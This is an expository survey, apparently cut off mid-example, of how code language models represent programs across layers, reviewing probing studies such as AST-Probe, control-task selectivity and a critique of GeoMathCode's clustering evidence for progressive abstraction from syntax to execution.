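# How language models represent code: from syntax to execution

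## What it means for a model to represent code at several levels

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, including computer code. Code has an exact grammar, so a parser (a program that analyses grammatical structure) can determine which parts of a program belong together. Its meaning is also exact, since anyone can run the code and record what happens at each step. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use both properties to investigate how much a model represents about a program. It might represent only which symbols appear where, or also how they fit together and what they do when a computer runs them.

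### One program and its levels

Three lines of Python are enough to show what there is to represent:

```
x = 3
for i in range(2):
    x = x + i
```

The loop runs twice, first with `i` equal to 0 and then with `i` equal to 1, so `x` is still 3 after the first pass and ends at 4.

A model takes in code as tokens, pieces of text that it reads or writes as one unit. Models split text differently, but `x`, `=` and `for` are each usually one token. Lexical information is what one can gather from the tokens alone, such as spelling, names and keywords.

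A parser turns the same text into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows how its parts are nested. Here the top of the tree has two branches, an assignment and a loop. The loop contains its variable `i`, the call `range(2)` and another assignment, which contains an addition of `x` and `i`.

Data flow is the record of where each value comes from. The `x` to the right of the last equals sign gets its value from line 1 on the first pass and from line 3 itself on the second. The tree does not contain this link. Values also have types: `x` and `i` are both integers, although the program does not declare their types. The program state is the values of all variables at one point in a run. After line 1 the state is `x` = 3, and at the end it is `x` = 4 and `i` = 1. The execution semantics of a program, or what it does when run, is the series of states it passes through.

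Small edits pull these levels apart.

| | Rename `x` to `total` | Replace `+` with `*` | Move line 3 out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | change | change | change |
| Shape of the tree | same | same | changes |
| Data flow | same | same | changes |
| Types | same | same | same |
| Successive values of `x` | 3, 3, 4 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 4 |
| Final value | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Renaming changes only the surface text. Multiplication keeps the tree's shape but changes the result, because the first pass multiplies 3 by 0. The last edit empties the loop, where Python then requires a placeholder, `pass`. The result is still 4, but only by coincidence, because `i` still holds 1 after the loop and is added to 3. So two programs can give the same answer but differ in both their structure and the steps they take, and an experiment that compares only final values would miss these differences.

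### The hypothesis

Inside a model, each token starts out as a list of numbers. A stack of layers revises the list, drawing on the lists of other tokens. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that depth. CodeLlama-7B, a model specialised in code, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 4,096 numbers. Models that generate code mostly work from left to right, so the hidden state of the first `x` in the example cannot reflect any later tokens. This means it cannot hold the final value, although the hidden state of the last token could.

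Zhang, Dai and Freitas (2026), in *GeoMathCode*, studied models that solve geometry problems by alternating written reasoning with Python code that draws diagrams. They inferred "a progressive abstraction process from lexical syntax to execution-level semantics" from how simple classifiers sorted the hidden states of that code. Elsewhere they write more cautiously of a "potential hierarchical abstraction dynamic". The stronger claim is worth testing, but its terms need to be clarified first. "Lexical syntax" combines two levels that the renaming edit separates. "Progressive" doesn't specify the dimension along which abstraction increases, and a process that hidden states "reveal" could be present in them in more than one sense.

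"Progressive" most obviously means from early layers to late ones. The hidden state of the final `i` would then first encode little more than the token's spelling, some layers later that it is the right-hand side of an addition inside a loop, and later still that `x` is now 4. Zhang and colleagues argue mainly from what changes in deeper layers, so their claim depends most on this reading.

A model can also progress during training. Halfway through, it might handle names and brackets well but still lose track of values. This order may not match the order across layers, and evidence from natural language suggests that it does not. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) reports experiments on 25 language models in six human languages. In the finished models, word identity was prominent in the early layers and weaker in later ones. During training, the representation of inflection (grammatical markings such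 as tense and number) settled early, while the representation of word identity kept changing.

A model can also make progress across tokens as it reads. It could represent `x` = 3 at the end of line 1 and `x` = 4 at the end of line 3, both at the same depth. A Python interpreter makes progress this way, which doesn't involve moving from words to meaning.

"Encoded" also has weaker and stronger meanings. In the weakest sense, a property is encoded if someone can predict it from the hidden states. In a stronger sense, the property organises the space of hidden states. If each hidden state is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, this means that points sharing the property lie close together or fill a region of their own. A property can be predictable without organising the space. For example, a single direction might separate integers from strings perfectly while the distances between points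 depend almost entirely on other things.

In the strongest sense, a model represents a property when it uses that information, so that changing the information changes the output in a predictable way. A property can be easy to read from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that a hidden state may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Evidence from natural language suggests that this happens in practice. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that probing for syntax fails to explain performance on targeted grammar tests. In *Echoes of BERT*, steering (pushing hidden states in a chosen direction to alter the output) had less effect in the middle layers of models that compressed those layers into few dimensions, even though the same properties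 remained easy to predict from them.

### Reading hidden states with a probe

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states while the model itself stays frozen. For example, to test whether hidden states encode if a token belongs to control flow (loops and conditions), data flow (assignments) or a function call, an experimenter runs a few thousand programs through the model, saves each token's hidden state after every layer, and gets the correct labels from a parser. The experimenter then trains a separate probe for each layer on most of the programs and tests it on the rest. Comparing accuracy across layers shows where the property is easiest to read. The procedure for program states is the same, except that the labels come from running the code.

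In its simplest form the probe computes

ŷ = g(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are the numbers that the probe learns, and *g* turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the categories. This is a linear probe. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and a property that such a probe can predict is linearly recoverable. Some researchers use a multilayer perceptron (MLP) instead, a small neural network of its own, in case the model stores the property in a more tangled form.

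A probe is itself trained, so it can learn the task instead of reading the answer from the hidden state. With three categories and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, even a linear probe has 12,288 weights, and an MLP can have far more. If the hidden state only identifies the token, the probe can memorise that `for` goes with control flow and `range` with function calls, and score well even if the model doesn't represent grammar. The risk is greater with program states, because a powerful enough probe might learn to run the program itself from tokens that the hidden state still records. One check is to give the same instructions different meanings and see whether a probe does just as well on those.

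*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe itself contributes to its accuracy. Its control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. In the code example, `for` might be labelled "function call", `x` "control flow" and `range` "data flow" in every program. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can get them right only by recognising each token and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 95% of the real labels right and 80% of the arbitrary ones, its selectivity is 15 points. If a larger probe gets 96% and 94%, its selectivity is only 2 points, so the extra point of accuracy on the real task is no reason to prefer it.

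Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model built on an older kind of network than today's models, for parts of speech in English. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes therefore had nearly the same accuracy on the real task but very different selectivity. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on in a sentence, MLPs remained more accurate even after Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity. They concluded that their simpler probe could not extract some information about syntax trees.

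Another of their results matters more for a hypothesis about depth. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, and earlier work had taken such differences to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was lower on the first layer, 26.0 against 31.4. Their explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and a word's identity largely predicts its part of speech. A probe on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors still reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. Many tokens in code also reveal their syntactic role, as `for` does by nearly always opening a loop, so a probe for "syntax" that does well in the earliest layers may be detecting keywords.

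Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a learned prompt. This method scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only about 20 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. Interpreting selectivity this way assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. But those labels depend on the word, and hidden states carry the word's identity, so low selectivity in an early layer partly measures how much lexical information is there.

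The control also has to test for the shortcut that a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed hidden states from successive positions in a model's written reasoning, where position alone predicted the label well. One of its controls therefore gave every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it.

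Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, used a different control when they probed two code models for types, the level between grammar and execution that the example's undeclared integers illustrate. They drew a fresh random label for each occurrence of a token. A probe cannot memorise such labels, so accuracy on the control stayed near chance, which is 12.5% with eight types. Selectivity for the type of a function's argument reached 87, but that is roughly accuracy minus chance and is not comparable to the 26.0 for ELMo. They guard against memorised names in the data instead, by giving every example new random identifiers. The result is still informative about depth, since selectivity peaked between layers 11 and 16 of 24 in one model and between layers 14 and 18 of 32 in the other.

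### The same idea in natural language

Researchers applied the idea of successive levels of representation across a model's layers to natural language before they applied it to code. Before neural networks became dominant, software for natural language processing (NLP) usually worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT, a widely used language model from Google, seemed to go through these steps in the same order, with parts of speech in the lower layers, then syntax, then the more semantic tasks. This was the average order, and it could differ for individual sentences.

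Part of their evidence is a number called the expected layer. They gave a probe access to the lowest layer, then to the lowest two, and so on up the stack, and noted the gain in score, Δ, that each new layer *l* brought. The expected layer is the average depth of those gains:

expected layer = Σ *l*·Δ(*l*) / Σ Δ(*l*)

If three layers add 20, 10 and 10 points, the expected layer is (1×20 + 2×10 + 3×10) / 40, or 1.75. A task with a higher expected layer depends more on later layers.

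Later work accepted the measurements but disputed much of their interpretation. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found that part-of-speech information is spread more widely across the layers than the position of the best score suggests. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results and then tested whether the layer depended on the kind of task or on context length, the distance between the words that a prediction involves. Context length made a large difference. When they compared examples of similar length, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than name recognition at every length. When they compared long dependencies with short names, the order reversed. By varying the mix of lengths, they could get 196 different rankings of the same seven tasks.

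Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, went further and concluded that the separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their probe also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and they found regularities stronger than those of depth. They argued that BERT does have linguistic structure, but that layer number may be the wrong way to explain it.

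The objection about context length applies at least as strongly to code. A model needs a few neighbouring tokens to determine that `i` belongs to the addition in line 3, but it needs the whole program to determine that `x` ends at 4. If information from distant tokens takes more layers to arrive, probes for program state will peak in later layers than probes for syntax in any model, even one that never builds anything like a tree.

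### What the hypothesis predicts

If the hypothesis holds across layers, lexical information should fade with depth. A probe for a variable's name should do worse in later layers, and the hidden states for the example and its renamed version should grow more similar. *Echoes of BERT* provides a precedent from natural language in its findings on word identity. But a model continuing the program may need to write `x` again, so the name has to be kept somewhere or recovered near the output. A dip in the middle layers would therefore fit the hypothesis about as well as a steady decline. Lexical information that stayed dominant from the first layer to the last would count against it.

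Probe performance should also peak at an earlier layer for syntax than for execution. The comparison has to use selectivity as well as accuracy, with a control suited to each task. The syntactic and execution-level questions should depend on code equally far back in the program. Otherwise, execution may peak later only because its questions depend on more distant code.

Finally, the model should compute the later levels from the earlier ones, which is what makes "process" the right word. The order of the peaks cannot establish this, because a model could compute values directly from the tokens without using its representation of the tree. Testing it requires an intervention, a change to the model's internal activity. The example first needs a small adjustment, since moving line 3 out of the loop leaves the result at 4. With `range(3)`, `x` ends at 6 if the line is inside the loop and at 5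 if it is outside. An experimenter could then alter the early hidden states so that they represent the line as outside, leave the tokens unchanged, and check whether the value that a probe reads from the later layers changes from 6 to 5. If it does, the later layers were using the structure. If it stays at 6, the case is weaker but still open, since, as Barez and colleagues note about a related test, the model may hold the same information in a second place that the experimenter did not alter.

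## Probes that recover syntax trees

The hypothesis assumes that at some depth a model represents a program's grammatical structure. Researchers have looked for that structure since 2021, first with questions about single tokens and then with probes that rebuild whole trees. Most of the early work is on small encoders, which read the entire text at once. A token's hidden state in an encoder can therefore reflect the code on both sides of it, unlike in the left-to-right models that generate code today.

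### From single tokens to unlabelled trees

Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, trained linear probes on BERT, which was pre-trained only on English, and on three related models pre-trained on code (CodeBERT, CodeBERTa and GraphCodeBERT). One task was to identify the type of tree node that a token in a Java method belongs to. There were 20 equally common types, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The probes' accuracy ranged from 85.5% to 92.55%, and BERT beat two of the three code models with 89.9%. The probes may therefore have used a shortcut, recognising tokens by their spelling. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, widened the comparison to eight code models and 15 tasks, and found that BERT was still competitive on some tasks.

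*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) included a baseline for this shortcut. The probes had to predict the route from the top of the tree down to a token (for example, first child, then second child, then first child), choosing from the 15 most common routes. The baseline always predicted the route that the token takes most often. Every pretrained model beat it, and on this task BERT did worse than the models trained on code. Hiding the keywords hardly changed the results, but hiding the punctuation made them worse on almost every task. So the probes were doing more than detecting keywords, although brackets and semicolons may have given them much of the structure.

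Layers 4 to 10 were usually the most informative for syntax, data flow, and whether a variable exists at a given point, so the best layers did not follow the order that the hypothesis predicts. On a task closer to execution, telling correct from incorrect solutions to a programming problem, all the models scored close to a baseline that only counts tokens.

Results also depend on the training a probe receives. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (2022) evaluated models without any training on the task, and they did worse on code syntax than a rule that always picks the token a fixed number of places away. Either the models represent syntax in a form that takes training to read, or the trained probes in other studies learned some of the syntax themselves.

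A probe that names a token's node or its route recovers only a small part of a tree. *What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) went further and recovered unlabelled binary trees, whose nodes split in two and have no names. Such a tree can show that `x`, `+` and `i` belong together, but not whether they form an addition or a comparison.

### How AST-Probe rebuilds a tree

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022), in *AST-Probe*, set out to recover the whole tree, including its labels. A probe predicts numbers and categories, so they first needed a way to write a tree as lists of numbers and categories without losing anything. Part of their own example is enough to show how this works:

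```
selected = element
break
```

The four tokens are *a* (`selected`), *b* (`=`), *c* (`element`) and *d* (`break`). In the syntax tree, a block contains an expression statement and a break statement. The expression statement contains only an assignment, and the assignment contains *a*, *b* and *c*.

The method turns this into a binary tree. A node with a single child merges with that child, so the expression statement and the assignment become one node. A node with three children gets an extra node, written ∅, which groups two of them. A node that leads only to a single token disappears, and its name becomes a label on the token. The result is:

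```
block                                   height 3
├── expression statement + assignment   height 2
│   ├── selected
│   └── ∅                               height 1
│       ├── =
│       └── element
└── break   (label: break statement)
```

Three lists now describe the tree. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, the first gives the height of the lowest node that contains both: 2 for *a* and *b*, 1 for *b* and *c*, and 3 for *c* and *d*. The second gives the names of those nodes. The third gives the labels on single tokens, and here only `break` has one.

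The tree can be rebuilt from the distances (2, 1, 3) by repeatedly splitting the tokens at the largest remaining distance. The largest, 3, is between *c* and *d*, so the first split gives {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*}. The next largest, 2, is between *a* and *b*, so the second split gives {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}. Adding the names, removing ∅ and separating the merged nodes then restores the original tree. Only the ranking of the distances matters, so (20, 0.5, 31) would produce the same tree.

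The probe has to find such distances in the hidden states. It computes

*d̂ᵢ* = ‖*Bhᵢ₋₁* − *Bhᵢ*‖²

where *hᵢ₋₁* and *hᵢ* are the hidden states of two neighbouring tokens and *B* is a matrix that the probe learns. In the main experiments *B* has 128 rows of 768 numbers. Training pushes the rows to have length one and to be perpendicular to each other, so *B* picks out 128 directions from the 768-dimensional space without stretching any of them. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado call the space that these directions span the syntactic subspace. If it had only two dimensions, and the four tokens landed at (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (5, 1), the squared distances between neighbours would be 4, 1 and 9. These have the same order as 2, 1 and 3, so the tree would come out right.

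The probe predicts node names from the same subspace. It learns one vector for each possible name, compares these vectors with the difference between the projected states of two neighbouring tokens, and chooses the closest match. It labels single tokens in a similar way, using their own projected states.

The probe's projection is a weighted sum, but the probe then squares the result, so the tree is not linearly recoverable in the strict sense. The splitting procedure also turns any list of distances into a well-formed tree, so the probe will get a few nodes right even when the hidden states are uninformative.

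### What the probe recovered

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado trained the probe on 20,000 code samples per language, in Python, JavaScript and Go, and tested it on 4,000 more. A predicted node counts as correct if its name, first token and last token all match the true tree. Suppose the probe labels the assignment in the example above as an augmented assignment (`+=`) and misses the break statement. It then predicts three nodes, two of them correct, while the true tree has four. Precision, the share of predicted nodes that are correct, is 2/3, and recall, the share of true nodes that the probe found, is 2/4. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.57.

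The probe used only CodeT5's encoder, not the separate part that writes output. The F1 scores at each model's best layer were:

| Model | Learned from | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | code, documentation, data flow | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| CodeBERT | code, documentation | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| CodeT5 | code, documentation | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa | English | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
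| CodeBERTa | code, documentation | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | (token vectors only) | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| CodeBERT without layers | (token vectors only) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The two baselines at the bottom keep CodeBERT's learned token vectors. One has no further layers, and the other passes the vectors through layers with random weights. Both therefore contain each token's identity, and the probe was trained on them in the same way as on the real models. It did only about half as well on them in Python, so neither the probe's capacity nor the tokens' spelling can account for the score of 0.75. A control task tests for memorisation more directly, but this comparison is a reasonable substitute.

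RoBERTa's score is harder to explain with the hypothesis. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado included RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to see whether a model without training on code would capture any of this structure. It captured most of what GraphCodeBERT did, gaining 0.31 over the random baseline in Python compared with GraphCodeBERT's 0.38. It also did slightly better than CodeBERTa, though CodeBERTa has only 6 layers to RoBERTa's 12.

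One explanation is that English also has brackets, quotation marks and nested phrases. A model trained on English learns which neighbouring tokens belong together, and 20,000 parsed programs are enough to teach the probe how those groups correspond to Python's nodes. If so, an F1 score of 0.68 does not mean that a model has learned Python's grammar, and the effect of training on code is closer to the remaining 0.07. A tree in the middle layers would also be weak evidence of a step towards execution, since a model trained only on English prose would be unlikely to learn such a step.

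All five models did best at an intermediate layer. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT peaked at layer 4 or 5 of 12, CodeT5 between layers 6 and 8, and RoBERTa at layer 5 or 8, depending on the language. CodeBERTa also peaked at layer 4 or 5, but that is rather late for a model with only 6 layers. The decline afterwards may have to do with how these models are trained. CodeBERT, for example, is trained to restore hidden tokens, so it has to produce the right word by its last layer. Troshin and Chirkova gave this explanation for their finding that the last layers were the best place to read a variable's hidden name.

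A separate experiment varied the size of the subspace from 8 to 512 dimensions in powers of two. Scores were best at 64 to 128 dimensions, or 8% to 17% of the 768 available. Smaller subspaces did not have enough room for the tree, and in larger ones the distances began to include information unrelated to syntax. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado concluded that models store syntax compactly. That is plausible, but part of the decline at larger sizes comes from the design of the probe, because its perpendicular rows of equal length cannot shrink an unhelpful direction. A probe that could rescale directions might not lose accuracy in the same way.

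Distance within the subspace therefore reflects the tree. Syntax organises this small part of the space of hidden states, which is a stronger result than syntax being predictable from the hidden states. Distances in the whole space can be different, as *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows with a short function. The variables `a` and `b` are next to each other in a condition, two steps apart in the tree, and `a` appears again in the return statement, four steps from its first occurrence. In CodeBERT, the distance between `a` and `b` was 85.45, but the distance between the two occurrences of `a` was only 65.78, so sharing a name brought tokens closer together than being near each other in the tree.

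Ma and colleagues use this example as an objection to distance-based probes, and add that the number of steps between two nodes is a poor measure of how closely they are related. The objection applies most directly to probes that use all the dimensions. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado raise a similar objection to Wan and colleagues' probe, and use the projection to address it.

### Keywords and the names beside them

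An F1 score of 0.75 still leaves roughly a quarter of the nodes wrong or missing, and Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado left it to later work to determine which ones. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) offer a possible answer in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They separated syntactic tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets, from identifiers, the names of variables and functions. They found that models encode relations within each group but not between the two.

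Part of Anand and colleagues' evidence comes from attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each token gives to others. Wan and colleagues had found that strong attention weights mostly connect tokens that are related in the tree. Anand and colleagues object that the cut-off of 0.3 used in that analysis discards more than 99.5% of all weights. Many of the best-scoring parts of the model just attended to the next token, which in code is nearly always related to the current one. With a lower cut-off, attention covered only 30% to 40% of the syntactic relations. Attention matched the tree much less closely once they counted the links between syntactic tokens and identifiers.

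For hidden states they used a method called DirectProbe, which has no classifier to train. It groups the hidden states of the training examples into clusters that each contain one label and don't overlap, and then labels a new example by its nearest cluster. The hardest task was to tell how far apart a keyword and another token are in the tree, from 2 to 6 steps. In `if x:` the distance from `if` to `x` is 2, and in `if x == y:` it is 3, so the task requires a distinction between kinds of condition. Accuracy in the final layer for two of their models, GraphCodeBERT and the much larger CodeGen (3.7 billion parameters), was as follows:

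| Model | Keyword paired with | 2 steps | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | any token | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | identifier | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| CodeGen | any token | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| CodeGen | identifier | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that hidden states lack the information to distinguish types of identifier and subtle differences in syntax, and that larger models encode less than smaller ones. Their results support a weaker claim. GraphCodeBERT gets worse when the other token is an identifier, but even 0.49 is well above the 0.20 expected from guessing among five distances. CodeGen does better on identifiers than on tokens in general, and its average on identifiers, 0.61, is the same as GraphCodeBERT's. The figures also come from the final layer, where AST-Probe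 had found less of the tree than in the middle layers.

CodeGen is also at a disadvantage because it processes code from left to right. When it processes `x` in `if x == y:`, it has not yet reached the `==`. The hidden states of `if` and `x` are therefore the same as in `if x:`, and no method could use them to tell whether the two tokens are 3 or 2 steps apart in the syntax tree. The information may well be present a token or two later. This weakens the argument that such models cannot work out which branch will run because a keyword's state lacks the condition that follows it.

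They also question whether linear probes are suitable. DirectProbe usually needed more clusters than there were labels, a sign that the classes do not form simple regions. But in the test with keywords and identifiers, four of the eight models in their main results needed exactly five clusters for five distances, which by the same criterion indicates a linear encoding. Troshin and Chirkova had also tried an MLP and got results similar to those from their linear probes. If some relations are not encoded linearly, linear probes underestimate how much syntax a model encodes, so positive results from these probes would still stand.

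### Syntax has more than one peak

The comparison by Ma and colleagues is the most directly relevant to layer depth. Its 2024 version covers four smaller models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and three larger ones, CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder and CodeT5+. Their probe is an MLP with a trained attention layer in front of it, and it does not use distances. It can compute more of the syntax itself than the other probes can, so its absolute scores are less informative than the differences between layers.

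The probe had two syntactic tasks. The first was to predict whether two pieces of code belong to the same small subtree. The second was to classify a token into one of about 35 roles, which distinguish, for example, the bracket around a condition from the bracket around a function's arguments. Accuracy on the subtree task peaked between layers 2 and 4 of 12 in the smaller models, and at layers 4 and 5 in the large ones, CodeLlama (32 layers) and StarCoder (40 layers). Token roles generally became easier to predict in deeper layers, with a peak around layer 10 of 12 in CodeT5.

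Probes recover different syntactic properties best at different layers, even within one model. Anyone claiming that syntax comes before execution therefore has to specify which property they mean, because some, such as token roles, peak late and could come after execution.

Ma and colleagues also tested three relations that they count as semantic: which statements depend on a condition, which depend on a value from elsewhere, and which can run directly after another. In the large models, these were again easiest to recover from the shallow layers, although the hypothesis would place them later. But a compiler can work them out from the program's text without running it, so they belong with data flow rather than program states. Of the three, the order in which statements can run is closest to execution, and it was the hardest to recover.

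The large models had no clear advantage over models with a small fraction of their parameters, and they did worse on token roles. Ma and colleagues suggest that syntax is harder to find among the other information in a space of 4,096 or 6,144 dimensions. CodeLlama and StarCoder are also at a disadvantage because they process code from left to right.

### Which early results survive

More recently, *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) confirmed that syntax is easy to read from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a left-to-right model with 28 layers. Wilam designed the prompts so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing a keyword. In half of them a keyword such as `while` does its usual job, and in the other half it appears in a string, a comment or a variable name. Linear probes for 24 constructs distinguished the two cases with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at every layer. This is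 the clearest evidence that hidden states contain a token's role as well as its spelling. However, the test is easy, since a nearby quotation mark or comment sign may be enough to pass it, and the scores are too close to the maximum to show whether any layer represents syntax better than another.

The evidence for a peak in the middle layers is less consistent. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found that accuracy at predicting syntax nodes is high in the early layers, dips in the middle and recovers towards the end. Ma and colleagues had already found a sharp rise in the last layer of CodeLlama and StarCoder. Models that write code may use the grammar again in the final layers because they have to produce a valid next token.

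The location also varies from model to model. Wilam counted the neurons that were active when a construct was present but not when its keyword merely appeared elsewhere. Their share was highest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek-Coder, a model of similar size. This held for both Python and Rust, so the depth depended on the model rather than the programming language.

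Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, repeated Anand and colleagues' tasks on two encoders of equal size, trained on the same amount of data. One was a transformer, like all the models described so far, and the other was a state-space model, which combines tokens with fixed filters instead of attention. Syntax again became harder to read in the transformer's final layers. The decline was smaller in the state-space model, where layer 8 of 12 gave the best results both for whether two tokens share a parent in the tree and for data flow. Results for tree distance were best at layer 10, so one form of syntax peaked later than data flow.

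Their results also qualify the claim that fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) damages a model's representation of syntax. After both models were fine-tuned to infer types, the transformer represented relations between nearby tokens better than before, while the state-space model represented them worse.

The estimate of 64 to 128 dimensions comes from encoders with 768 numbers per token, and there is no reason to expect the same figure, or the same percentage, in a model with 4,096. *CoHalLo* (2025) adapts the probing method to locate hallucinated code, meaning code that a model has made up. It measures each distance down from the top of the tree instead of up from the tokens. This should suit left-to-right models better, because a node's height depends on code inside it that the model may not have reached yet.

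### A readable tree and a used tree

In AST-Probe, the matrix *B*, the squared distances and the splitting procedure all lie outside the model. The model need not compute those distances, and its later layers may never use those 128 directions. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) gives the same warning about probes in general.

Some evidence suggests that models can perform well even when probes recover the syntax tree poorly. Anand and colleagues note that fine-tuned models do better at their tasks than the originals, although the fine-tuned models encoded syntax less well in their tests. *DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) probed four small networks that are not language models and were built to detect copied code or summarise what code does. Although these networks receive a syntax tree, or a graph of the possible paths through a program, as input, the probe usually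 recovered little of it. Accuracy on the positions, connections and labels of nodes ranged from 8% to 43%, with one exception.

The exception was a network that estimates how many edits separate two such graphs of paths. From its hidden states, the probe recovered the connections between nodes with 98.5% accuracy, but their labels with only 39%. Connections matter a great deal for that task, so the network seems to have retained the information the task required and discarded much of the rest. (These scores are not comparable with AST-Probe's, because this probe had to predict exact positions and labels instead of an order.) All four networks performed well at their tasks, evidently without a complete tree.

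Wilam also switched off the construct-specific neurons in Qwen, one layer at a time. For `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`, this reduced the probability of the correct token more when the word was used as a keyword than when it was not, and more than switching off equally many random neurons did. The effects were small, and they were marginal for `for` loops and function definitions. For `break`, switching off random neurons had a larger effect, although Wilam's probes could identify all these constructs almost perfectly at any layer. The model may still use the information that the probe reads for `break`, since that information could be spread over many weakly active neurons that the method leaves out.

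AST-Probe would allow a more direct test. Its projection splits each hidden state into a part inside the syntactic subspace and a part outside it. An experimenter could delete the part inside, run CodeBERT's remaining layers, and measure how well it predicts masked brackets and keywords. If it did much worse than after deleting 128 random directions, the later layers must have been using something in that subspace. If it did just as well, they did not need the tree that the probe had found for this task.

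## Geometry and clustering of hidden states

Probes for syntax trees test for a property that the experimenter chose in advance. Another method treats hidden states as points in space and examines which ones lie close together. Zhang and colleagues did this for code in *GeoMathCode*, and their claim of progressive abstraction depends heavily on the result. They argue that the hidden states of function calls first cluster by the function's name, then regroup in deeper layers by what the functions do when run. The measurements are consistent with this account, but also with one in which the deeper layers add no information about execution.

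### The GeoMathCode experiment

The dataset has 10,000 geometry and other mathematics problems for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them with a diagram. These are the paper's stated totals, but its breakdown of the training set by number of reasoning steps adds up to 16,413. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the step-by-step solutions, including their Python code. Zhang and colleagues ran the code, sent failures back for another attempt, and had a stronger model check the answers and reasoning.

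For the experiment on code, they took the generated Python from the middle step of each solution and labelled it with a parser. Broad labels distinguished control flow, data flow and function calls, and finer labels subdivided the function calls. They collected the matching hidden states from Qwen3.5-9B, a model that handles both images and text, and from a version they had fine-tuned on the dataset. Then they trained two kinds of classifier on each layer.

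A k-nearest-neighbours classifier (KNN) labels a point by a vote among the labelled points closest to it. Zhang and colleagues used the default settings of the scikit-learn library, which count the five closest points by straight-line distance. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates the classes with flat boundaries placed as far from the points as possible. KNN is accurate only if a point's nearest neighbours share its label, so it measures local structure. The SVM needs only directions along which the classes are separated, even if each class is widely scattered in other directions, so it measures global separability.

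The SVM was more accurate than KNN, whose accuracy fell in deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues plot these results but don't give the numbers in the text. The broad categories stayed relatively stable, while the finer distinctions changed more from layer to layer. From the SVM results, they infer that the model still distinguishes the functions along "global semantic directions", and from the KNN results, that calls with similar roles, such as plotting, have begun to overlap. They interpret this as the model moving functions out of separate lexical groups and into "shared execution-semantic manifolds", regions of the space that correspond to roles in a running program.

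But both classifiers were predicting the same labels. If the label is which function the code calls, an SVM that stays accurate in deep layers shows that the function's identity is still linearly recoverable there. That is lexical information, which should fade in those layers according to the hypothesis. The experiment gives no reason to interpret the SVM's continued accuracy as evidence of semantic information and KNN's drop in accuracy as a loss of lexical information.

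### How KNN can fail when nothing has changed

A small example shows how the two classifiers can give different results. Suppose a program calls two functions, `plot` and `array`, and each hidden state has 101 numbers. The first number is 1 for every `plot` and −1 for every `array`, at every layer. The other 100 are unrelated to the function and vary randomly and independently around zero, with a standard deviation *s* that grows with depth.
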